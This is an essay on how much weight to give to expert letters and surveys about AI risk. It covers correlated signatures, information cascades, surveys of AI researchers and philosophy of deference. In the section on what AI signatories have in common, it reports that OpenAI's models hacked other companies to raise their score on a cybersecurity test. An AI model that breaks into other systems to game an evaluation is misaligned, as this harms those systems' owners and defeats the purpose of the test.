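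The formula is only an approximation for signatures, because a signature is a yes or a no rather than a numerical estimate. It still correctly describes how much the share of people who are right varies from one question to the next. But the chance that most of them are right depends on the whole pattern of influence, which the correlation between pairs doesn't fully capture.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model with an opinion leader whom everyone else copies some of the time. If the leader and a thousand followers would each be right 60% of the time on their own, and each follower copies the leader half the time, the correlation between two followers' opinions is 0.25. The thousand opinions are then worth about four independent ones. A majority of three to five independent people would be right 65% to 68% of the time, but the majority of the followers is right only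 60% of the time because it always sides with the leader.

If the followers copy the leader only a tenth of the time, the correlation is 0.01 and the formula gives 91 opinions, whose majority would be right about 97% of the time. The true figure is above 99%. So the formula can overestimate or underestimate the number of independent opinions when they are yes-or-no, but it is good enough to distinguish a list equivalent to five independent opinions from one equivalent to five hundred.

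### What AI signatories have in common

Researchers at the leading AI companies read the same papers and live through the same events. For example, OpenAI disclosed a security breach a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared. According to Axios, OpenAI's models had hacked the other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The Decoder points out that Dawn Song of Meta cites the same test, ExploitGym, in her comment on the statement. Probably every signatory had heard about the breach. If it made AI look more dangerous than it is, it misled all of them at once. If it was a fair warning, the signatures add little to that evidence for a reader who already knows about the breach.

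The signatories' arguments also overlap. Song, Danny Sawyer of Google and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines all wrote that a mechanism for slowing AI down would turn out badly if people had to invent it during a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, and Alex Zhao of OpenAI brought up the Manhattan Project. These ideas are natural enough that several people could have had them separately, but they also circulate in essays that many AI researchers read. Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked in his comment to one he had published on the subject in March.

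Four employers account for 98% of the people on the first day's list. Colleagues use the same unreleased models, hear the same internal talks and know their company's position. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment with what OpenAI had said about keeping humans in control, and added that he strongly agreed. Signatories from different companies are also less separate than they look. John Schulman signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, but he co-founded OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao of Meta and Jan Leike of Anthropic also used to work at OpenAI.

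Famous early names can influence later signers. The first seven people listed on the *Pacing the Frontier* site all have "chief" in their titles, such as chief scientist or chief executive, and anyone who opened the page to decide whether to sign saw them first. The superintelligence statement had even more famous supporters. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) reported its launch and put the scientists last in the headline. Nearly 119,000 people have signed since then, and many of them must have known who had signed before.

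### How to judge the correlation

Nobody can measure r for the signatories of a letter, because that would require a long series of questions that they had all answered and whose correct answers we now know. We can estimate it roughly by asking how much one signatory's mistake would tell us about another's. If each signatory has a 20% chance of being wrong about a claim, and we learn that one of them is wrong, how likely is another to be wrong too?

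If learning that one signatory was wrong raises the chance that another was wrong from e to q, the correlation between their errors is r = (q − e) / (1 − e). A rise from 20% to 44% means a correlation of 0.3, a rise to 28% means 0.1, and a rise to 20.8% means 0.01. Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan founded Anthropic together and both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Almost anyone who learned that Amodei was wrong about the need to pace AI would raise their estimate that Kaplan was wrong by at least one percentage point.

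Another approach is to ask how much of their evidence two people share, a problem Robert Clemen studied in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). Two engineers might each base an opinion on ten test runs, six of which they both watched. If the runs are equally informative, the correlation between the engineers' errors is 0.6, and their two opinions together are worth 1.25 independent opinions, or 12.5 test runs. A reader who could look at the runs themselves would have 14, so some evidence is lost when people pass on only their opinions, even if they are honest.

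How closely researchers' errors are correlated also depends on the claim. If a pause would backfire for a reason most AI researchers overlook, such as how the Chinese government would respond, nearly everyone who expected it to work would be making the same mistake. Their errors about whether AI can already do their own jobs should be less correlated, because their jobs differ.

Agreement between rivals counts for more than agreement between colleagues, because rivals have less in common. To illustrate, suppose the correlation between two people's opinions is 0.3 if they work at the same company and 0.1 if they don't, though both numbers are guesses. Four signatories from one company would count as 2.1 independent opinions, and four from different companies would count as 3.1. All 1,134 people on the first day's list would count as only about 6, so one person from each of the four biggest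 employers would provide about half the evidence in the whole list.

People who reach the same conclusion by different methods are also less likely to share a mistake. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society judged the speed of AI progress by the open questions that models had solved. Song judged it by how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a year earlier he wrote his own code, and now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs his experiments. Any of these three kinds of evidence could be misleading, since a model might do well on a test and badly elsewhere, but it is unlikely that all three would mislead for the same reason.

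The correlation can also be negative. If one forecaster tends to overestimate AI and another tends to underestimate it, their errors partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.3, two opinions are as informative as almost three independent ones.

### Information cascades

It is sometimes rational for people to ignore good evidence of their own and follow the crowd. The economist Abhijit Banerjee gave a well-known example in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). A hundred people have to choose between two neighbouring restaurants. General opinion slightly favours the first, but 99 of the hundred have private information that the second is better. The one person whose information favours the first restaurant happens to choose first, and goes there. The next person sees this, reasons that their two pieces of private information cancel out, and follows general opinion to the first restaurant.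 The third person is in the same position, and so is everyone after them, so all hundred end up in the worse restaurant.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gave this process its name. In a simple version of its model, people decide one after another whether to accept a claim. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time, and sees what earlier people decided but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

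1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their own clue.
2. The second person can infer the first person's clue from the decision. If the two clues conflict, they balance, so the second person also follows their own.
3. If the first two people both accepted the claim, the third knows of two clues in its favour. These outweigh a single clue against it, so the third person accepts the claim whatever their own clue is.
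4. The fourth person realises that the third would have accepted it anyway and learns nothing from that decision. They are therefore in the same position as the third person, and so is everyone after them.

The first two people are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. Otherwise their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The crowd is therefore wrong in 16 out of every 52 cases, or 31%. A thousand people in a cascade are right 69% of the time, about as often as the majority of five people who decide independently.

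A cascade is also fragile. Everyone in it can work out that the crowd's choice depends on a couple of clues, so a little new public information may reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fashions can disappear as suddenly as they arrive.

In this model, people see refusals as well as acceptances, so two early refusals can start a cascade against the claim. Someone who opens a public letter sees a growing list of names but not the people who read it and left without signing. A visitor who forgets about those people will take the list as stronger evidence than it is. But people can also sign for reasons other than belief, and a visitor who knows this has less reason to copy them. Nobody has shown that a cascade produced any of the letters about AI.

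The model suggests that early names are stronger evidence than late ones. The researchers the Future of Life Institute approached before it published the pause letter couldn't see thousands of signatures, so they had to rely more on their own judgement. Later signatories may have judged for themselves too, but a reader can't tell which of them did.

### Does talking make a group less accurate?

If copying is harmful, one might expect groups to become less accurate whenever people can see each other's opinions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this with 144 students in Zurich in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). They asked the students to estimate facts they were unlikely to know, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006, whereas earlier experiments had often used questions without a correct answer, such as which songs are good.

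The students were in groups of twelve, each student in a separate cubicle, and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average answer for some questions, everybody's answers for others, and neither for the rest. They earned money for accurate answers and had nothing to gain by conforming.

The students' first guesses about the number of murders were individually poor, but the median guess was 170, quite close to the correct number of 198. When students could see other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become significantly more accurate. The correct answer often ended up near the edge of the range of estimates instead of in the middle.

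Individual students could still have benefited. Suppose the correct answer is 18 and two people guess 10 and 30, then talk and revise their guesses to 19 and 21. The average is 20 both times, so the pair is no more accurate as a group, although each person is much closer to the truth. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data later in 2011 and found that individuals had improved. But an outsider who asks the two people in the example for advice is now worse off in one respect. The wide gap between 10 and 30 reflected how uncertain the answer was, whereas 19 and 21 look precise even though the correct answer isn't between them.

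Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can also improve a group's answer. They put people into online networks of 40. In decentralised networks, where everyone was connected to the same number of others, the group's average became more accurate after people saw their neighbours' estimates. This happened because people with accurate estimates changed them less, so the others moved towards them. In centralised networks, where a few people had far more influence than everyone else, the group's answer was as likely to get worse as to get better, depending on whether those few people were right. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's, so the researchers could separate the effect of influence from the effect of thinking twice.

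Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, concluded that centralisation is the most important property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, disagree that decentralised networks are always better. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that which network does better depends on people's first guesses. When people estimate large quantities, a few often guess far too high, which distorts the plain average. A network with an influential person in the middle can then do better, because that person is unlikely to be one of those few. If the first guesses are spread evenly around a central value, decentralised networks do better.

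All these experiments used numerical questions with known answers, so they are an imperfect guide to yes-or-no opinions about AI policy. They do suggest that agreement can be evidence even among people who have talked to each other. AI researchers who argue with each other probably have better opinions than they would if they never spoke. But their field looks more like a centralised network than a decentralised one, since a few scientists and company leaders have a very large audience. And when researchers have been talking to each other for years, a reader can't judge how certain the answer is from how closely they agree.

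### Can a follower's opinion count as evidence?

Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper on choosing between experts contains the classic argument against counting followers. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A disciple would agree with the guru whether the belief was true or false, so once we know what the guru thinks, the disciple's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand disciples provide no more evidence than one. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which don't become more credible because more people repeat them.

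David Coady objected in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that followers usually choose whom to follow. If a sensible person trusts one expert and not another, that is some evidence that the first deserves trust. A reader who knows nothing about either expert can learn from that choice, even if the follower couldn't have worked out the answer alone. Goldman could reply that such a follower differs from the disciples, because the follower would have chosen someone else if the expert had been unreliable. A reader who already knows the expert's record would learn little from the follower's choice.

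In *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), Jennifer Lackey more broadly defends people who get their beliefs from others. She argues that they can still take responsibility for a belief by considering whether the source is reliable and watching for evidence that the belief is false. People who do this would have noticed some errors, so their agreement shows that they didn't find any. A mathematician who checks a colleague's proof depends on the colleague for every step, but the check is still useful.

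Suppose an expert's signature has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves a reader from even odds to 75%. A colleague reads the expert's argument before deciding whether to sign as well. If the claim is true, the colleague agrees 90% of the time. If it is false, the colleague often spots the flaw and agrees only 45% of the time. The second signature therefore has a ratio of 2, and the combined ratio of 6 should move the reader to 86%. That is higher than the 75% if the colleague had signed without checking the argument, but lower than the 90% if an equally reliable second expert had reached the same view independently.

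Lackey is right that most followers aren't disciples, and her argument fits Goldman's test, since he dismisses only those who would have agreed regardless of the truth. How likely a particular follower would have been to notice a mistake matters in practice, and it depends on what the claim is about. An engineer whose colleague had persuaded them that AI is taking over AI research would soon notice if it were false, because the models would keep failing at the engineer's own work. If the same colleague had persuaded the engineer that a six-month pause would lower the risk of catastrophe, the engineer could believe it for years without coming across any evidence against it.

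## What do surveys of AI researchers show that letters cannot?

The Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction with a list of people who agreed with it. Pollsters later asked people the Center had not chosen whether they agreed with the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Each figure is a share of a defined group, though neither settles whether the sentence is right.

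Surveys of experts can avoid several faults of letters. The people running a survey choose whom to ask before they know anyone's opinion, and they can report what share responded. Someone who thinks a pause would be a disaster gets the same question as someone who campaigns for one. Respondents can also answer in degrees instead of only yes or no. These advantages depend on who answers and how the questions are worded, and the teams behind the two largest surveys of AI researchers disagree about both.

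### What 2,778 researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of its largest survey, which took place in October 2023. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and wrote to everyone whose address they could find. Of the 18,459 with a working address, 2,778 (15%) answered. A trial had shown that a $50 reward brought in many more replies, so they offered it to everyone.

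Respondents received a random selection of the questions. They all got one general question about the worst outcomes, and nearly all then got one of three more specific ones.

| What respondents estimated | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 47% |
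| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause such an outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Opinions varied widely. For the question in the second row, Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. On another question, 55% thought that people's concerns about AI risk were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

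Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years "would make you ...". Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". In total, 35% preferred slower progress and 39% preferred faster. The signatures on the pause letter, published seven months earlier, did not show how many researchers wanted faster progress.

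The survey also shows that many researchers see a danger but don't want to slow down. In the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance, but only 35% preferred slower progress. If the people who answered the two questions were alike, at least 23% of researchers saw that much risk and still didn't prefer slower progress. Many of them may have preferred another remedy, since 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

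All these answers predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, and researchers' opinions can change quickly. In 2022, respondents as a group gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, but fourteen months later the date was 2047. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on its 2024 survey, describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". A figure from 2023 is better evidence of what researchers thought after the release of ChatGPT than of what they think now.

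### The 85% who did not answer

A reader called lilly, commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks and so may not have opened the survey. They would have answered differently from those who did, a problem known as non-response bias.

Nonresponse bias could in principle be very large. Only 15% of the pool responded, and 38% of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share across the whole pool could be anywhere from about 6%, if every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, to about 91%, if every nonrespondent would have given at least 10%. The response rate alone can't narrow this range, which depends on how much nonrespondents differed from respondents.

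If only 20% of researchers were actually worried, about 29% of them and 12% of the others would have had to respond to produce the survey's published result. Worried researchers would then have been about two and a half times as likely to respond, which is a big difference but not an absurd one. The difference is far bigger with a letter, because people who reject the text hardly ever sign it.

Grace and colleagues compared public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person in the pool. Most of these traits had little connection with people's answers, so correcting for them would hardly change the results. But public information doesn't include nonrespondents' private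 estimates of extinction risk, so this check could miss a bias unrelated to gender, career or employer.

Other evidence addresses more directly whether people's opinions about AI risk affected who took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), in which Grace defends the methods, points out that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. If the subject of extinction had put people off, more of them should have left when they came to it. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

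This last comparison is the most convincing, and it makes the 5% median hard to dismiss as the work of a few activists. But researchers who think the topic is silly may still have avoided the survey. When AI Impacts asked people why they had declined its 2024 survey, two of the twelve who replied cited what they expected such research to lead to. Twelve replies are far too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that some researchers do stay away because of their opinions. The shares in the table could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

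### Can both 3% and 38% be right?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% of the replies were about existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%).

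In June and July 2024, the survey team invited 99,516 authors chosen at random from an online archive where scientists post papers. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. After removing questionnaires that were unfinished or lacked recorded consent, the team analysed 4,260 questionnaires, from 4.3% of the people invited.

| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
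|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June to July 2024 |
| Pool | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of papers in AI-related categories, including people who apply AI in other fields or study its social effects |
| Invited | 20,066 (18,459 with working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Answers used | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Main question on extinction | How probable is it? | None; respondents name their greatest worry |

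The same person could easily contribute to both results. A researcher might give extinction a 10% chance at some point this century and also be certain that fake videos are already distorting elections. That researcher would be among the 38% when asked for a probability, but may well write "misinformation" when asked for one greatest worry. A question about the greatest worry produces a ranking, and a researcher can find extinction alarming and still rank it second.

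The 2023 survey found largely the same main worries among researchers. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only one of the two surveys asked for the probability of the worst case.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. They used 51 categories and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4%). Combining the three would give at most 8.4%, since one reply could fall into several categories. That maximum is still a small minority, but it is more than twice the headline figure. The team did combine related categories for misuse, and reported that nearly 25% of the replies mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

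O'Donovan and colleagues also report that 87% of researchers believe the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks. Tech Brew (2025) splits this figure into 54% who see more benefits and 33% who see roughly equal benefits and risks. Another 9% see more risks, so it is equally accurate to report that 42% think the risks are at least as great as the benefits. Readers can infer little about views on extinction from either summary, because a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a small chance of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

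The team concludes that researchers hold more varied views than the public debate suggests, and the replies support this well. But one member, Karanam, went further in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The survey doesn't suggest this, because respondents who were very concerned about extinction but even more concerned about something else couldn't show it in their answer to that question.

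### The dispute over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey was "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They think it treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for the probability of extinction reveals little about how diverse or uncertain their views are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

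Grace had answered much of this in October 2025, after the team's first report on its survey. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but considers them informative. People often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and a survey can refute that even if every estimate in it is poor. Governments also have to guess about the future when they decide whether to rush a technology or regulate it. They can use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people or rely on the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

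Grace thinks the UCL survey's method is weaker because its response rate was lower and its first report described no attempt to measure or reduce non-response bias. The 2026 paper describes the sampling in detail and acknowledges that people who choose to answer such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

Both sides are partly right. People asked for a probability will give a number even if they have never thought about the matter, and the number looks more precise than the belief behind it. But the claim that the 2023 survey hides diversity is hard to accept, since its main finding is how widely researchers disagree. It also included questions about everyday harms such as inequality and bias. The 2023 survey is better for estimating how many researchers take extinction seriously, because its questions addressed extinction directly, while the UCL survey is more useful for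 finding out what researchers would bring up themselves.

### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey also shows how sensitive experts are to wording, because Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of the same question. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of this reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance of it happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers can be converted into the year when the chance reaches 50%, which was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

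The gap between tasks and occupations was even bigger. Combining both versions, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, were asked about all occupations instead, and their date was 2116. The dates are almost 70 years apart, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

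Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of obstacles that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind.

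The answers to the extinction questions may contain a smaller inconsistency. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet 51% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader question. Different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap could be due to chance.

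The effect can be extreme among the general public. In a Forecasting Research Institute study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that people who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%.

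Letters are still no better a guide to expert opinion. A letter's wording affects who signs at least as much as a survey's wording affects the answers, but every potential signatory sees the same text, so nobody can measure the effect. We know how unstable researchers' predicted dates are only because a survey team tried two versions of the question. The question about the pace of progress had only one version, and the gap between 35% and 39% is small enough that different wording could have put the supporters of slower progress ahead.

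### Surveys select people too

The choice of whom to survey strongly affects the result. Kestin and Soares put almost the same extinction question to the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares presented the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because the audience question asked people to assume that outsiders would largely leave AI companies alone, and AI had advanced a lot since 2023. But much of the gap must arise because people who expect AI to be harmless rarely attend such talks. The audience also endorsed the Center for AI Safety's sentence at a far higher rate (93%) than other groups did.

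A survey of one company's staff can also be skewed by who works there. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. These gaps could reflect what the staff have seen or who chooses to work there, as could Anthropic's high signing rate for *Pacing the Frontier*.

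Surveys of published authors, by contrast, underrepresent researchers at AI companies. Scientists who work on unreleased models often can't publish what they do, and people in industry were less likely to answer the 2023 survey. More than three quarters of the UCL team's respondents worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues fear that researchers' opinions will become harder to obtain as secretive companies take over more of the field. Most of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are therefore not among those who answer these surveys. If AI researchers in companies have seen something that university researchers haven't, a representative survey of authors could miss it.

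Who takes part in a survey can bias its results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to answer its survey, but that there are too few of them to change the result much.

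Even a representative sample would include people who have never encountered the arguments they are judging. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety and what they thought of its arguments. The experts split into those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

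The unconcerned experts would not necessarily worry if they read more. Their lack of concern could explain their lack of familiarity, because people who find a subject far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about cause and effect for a similar pattern in their survey, where the median extinction estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. Field's sample is also small, but the results are still a reason not to assume that every respondent has considered the arguments and rejected them.

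### Who has asked about a pause?

Surveys of AI experts are mostly about the technology, but some also cover what respondents want. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing human-level AI directly. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts found that they, like the public, wanted more regulation.

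Opinion may since have moved towards slowing down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This figure is not directly comparable with the 35% of 2023, so it does not show that support has risen by half. "Frontier" refers only to the most advanced models, and someone could want those to slow down while hoping for faster progress in medical AI. The two groups of respondents may also differ. Nor does the share who favour a slowdown measure what researchers think it would do.

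The 2023 question on pace comes closer to a policy-effect claim, because respondents had to imagine how different speeds would turn out. But Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This assumption makes the question clearer and removes most of what people argue about. If it holds, nobody cheats and China slows down as much as the United States. A researcher who supports a worldwide slowdown but opposes an American one should therefore choose "slower", just like a researcher who supports both.

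Specialists in international relations are better placed to judge whether rivals would slow down together. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that more than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% think domestic regulators and courts will keep up. The experts consider an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% say a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change. These answers are useful for judging whether governments will coordinate a pause, but Brandt and Segal report no estimate of what a pause would achieve.

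The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has the best design for following expert opinion over time, since it surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month about "AI's future capabilities, adoption, and effects" (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also shows disagreement that an average would hide. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) criticises a question that offered only three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. A person who expects less progress than the slow scenario has to choose it anyway, and so appears to expect more progress than they do.

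None of the results described here includes an estimate of the effects of a policy on AI, which are different from the effects of AI itself. To get one, a survey team could ask how the chance of a catastrophe before 2050 would change if the leading companies stopped training larger models for six months. It could tell a random half of the respondents that Chinese companies would take part and the other half that they wouldn't. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much experts think the effect of a pause depends on Chinese participation. The team could also offer "don't know" as an answer and report the results separately for AI researchers and for people who study China or arms control.

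## When experts are divided, should an outsider defer to them or judge the arguments?

Suppose a survey team asked hundreds of experts what a six-month pause would do, and half expected it to lower the risk of catastrophe while the other half expected no benefit or even harm. A reader would know what the experts think but would still have to decide what to believe. They could follow the experts they trust most, settle on a view between the two, or study the arguments and make up their own mind. Philosophers disagree about how much a person's own reasoning should count once they know an expert's opinion, and a divided field is the hardest case for all of their positions.

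### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the most deferential answer in a 2012 book. She defines an authority as someone whom a person conscientiously judges to be better than they are at finding the truth about a subject. On her preemption view, quoted in *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), an authority's belief in a claim, p, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The person may remember their own reasons but should no longer weigh them, just as a driver who accepts the law stops at a red light without considering how late they are.

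The main argument for deferring to an authority comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority is right 90% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, and a layperson is right 60% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the authority's. The two will disagree in 42% of cases, and the authority will be right in 86% of those. A layperson who overrules the authority therefore trades an 86% chance of being right for a 14% chance.

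Zagzebski describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to bet on green only three times out of four, so they are right 62.5% of the time. In her view, someone who usually but not always follows an expert makes a similar mistake.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects this whole approach in favor of the total-evidence view, on which an expert's opinion may be very strong evidence, but a layperson should still weigh it with everything else they know. Otherwise they couldn't reject even an outrageous claim. If a churchgoer regards their pastor as an authority on morals and the pastor declares that women are morally inferior to men, preemption would require the churchgoer to set aside all their evidence to the contrary. People who grow up in a cult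 may also sincerely judge its leaders to be authorities.

Jäger replies that cult leaders count as authorities only if it is enough that their followers believe them to be better informed. If an authority must actually be better informed, cult leaders don't qualify, though their followers still can't tell. Jäger himself objects that authorities don't know everything. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, once carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, ordered a different route at 5,500 feet and took off without explaining. Bocheński went along, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan.

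Some defenders of preemption have narrowed it to meet such cases. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version in which an expert's opinion replaces a layperson's evidence only if the evidence belongs to the expert's own field and the layperson has no reason to think the expert has ignored it. On this view, Geoffrey Hinton's opinion of a pause could replace a layperson's reasons about neural networks, but not their reasons about Chinese politics. Since the effect of a pause depends on several fields, even this strict theory requires little deference to any one person on that question.

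*Expertise and Authority* (2019) proposes a compromise in which laypeople treat an expert as an authority or as an adviser, depending on the circumstances. They could take an engineer's word for how long a training run lasts, but treat the same engineer's view of a pause as advice.

Conflict between experts is harder for the preemption view to handle. Suppose a layperson is 60% confident, from their own reading, that a pause would help, and then hears from two equally reliable experts, one who agrees and one who doesn't. On the total-evidence view, the two opinions cancel out and the layperson stays at 60%. On the preemption view, each expert's belief should replace the layperson's reading, but the beliefs contradict each other, and the layperson has no basis left for choosing between them. Lackey adds that rival experts often also disagree about many related matters, including who the experts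 are.

A defender of preemption could answer that the authority is the field as a whole. A divided field has no settled belief, so on this view the layperson should suspend judgement. Suspending judgement may be wiser than staying at 60%, which makes sense only if the layperson's reading was good. The total-evidence view correctly allows people to use their own reasons, but it doesn't specify how much those reasons are worth.

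### More information or better judgement?

In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall pointed out that there are two reasons to defer to someone. A database expert has more information, while an analyst expert is better at working out what a given body of information supports. On AI, an engineer who works with unreleased models is mainly a database expert, and a superforecaster is mainly an analyst.

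A layperson can adopt a database expert's probability if the expert already has all of the layperson's information. An analyst may lack something the layperson knows, in which case the layperson should ask what the analyst would conclude after learning it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser trusted in this way a guru.

Hall's distinction also matters when experts conflict. Suppose two experts start at even odds on a claim, and one ends up 90% confident in it and the other 30%. If they reason equally well but have seen separate evidence, a listener should combine that evidence by multiplying their odds. Multiplying 9 to 1 by 3 to 7 gives 27 to 7, or 79%. If they have seen exactly the same evidence, at least one of them has misjudged it. A listener who can't tell which might reasonably settle near the middle, at about 60%.

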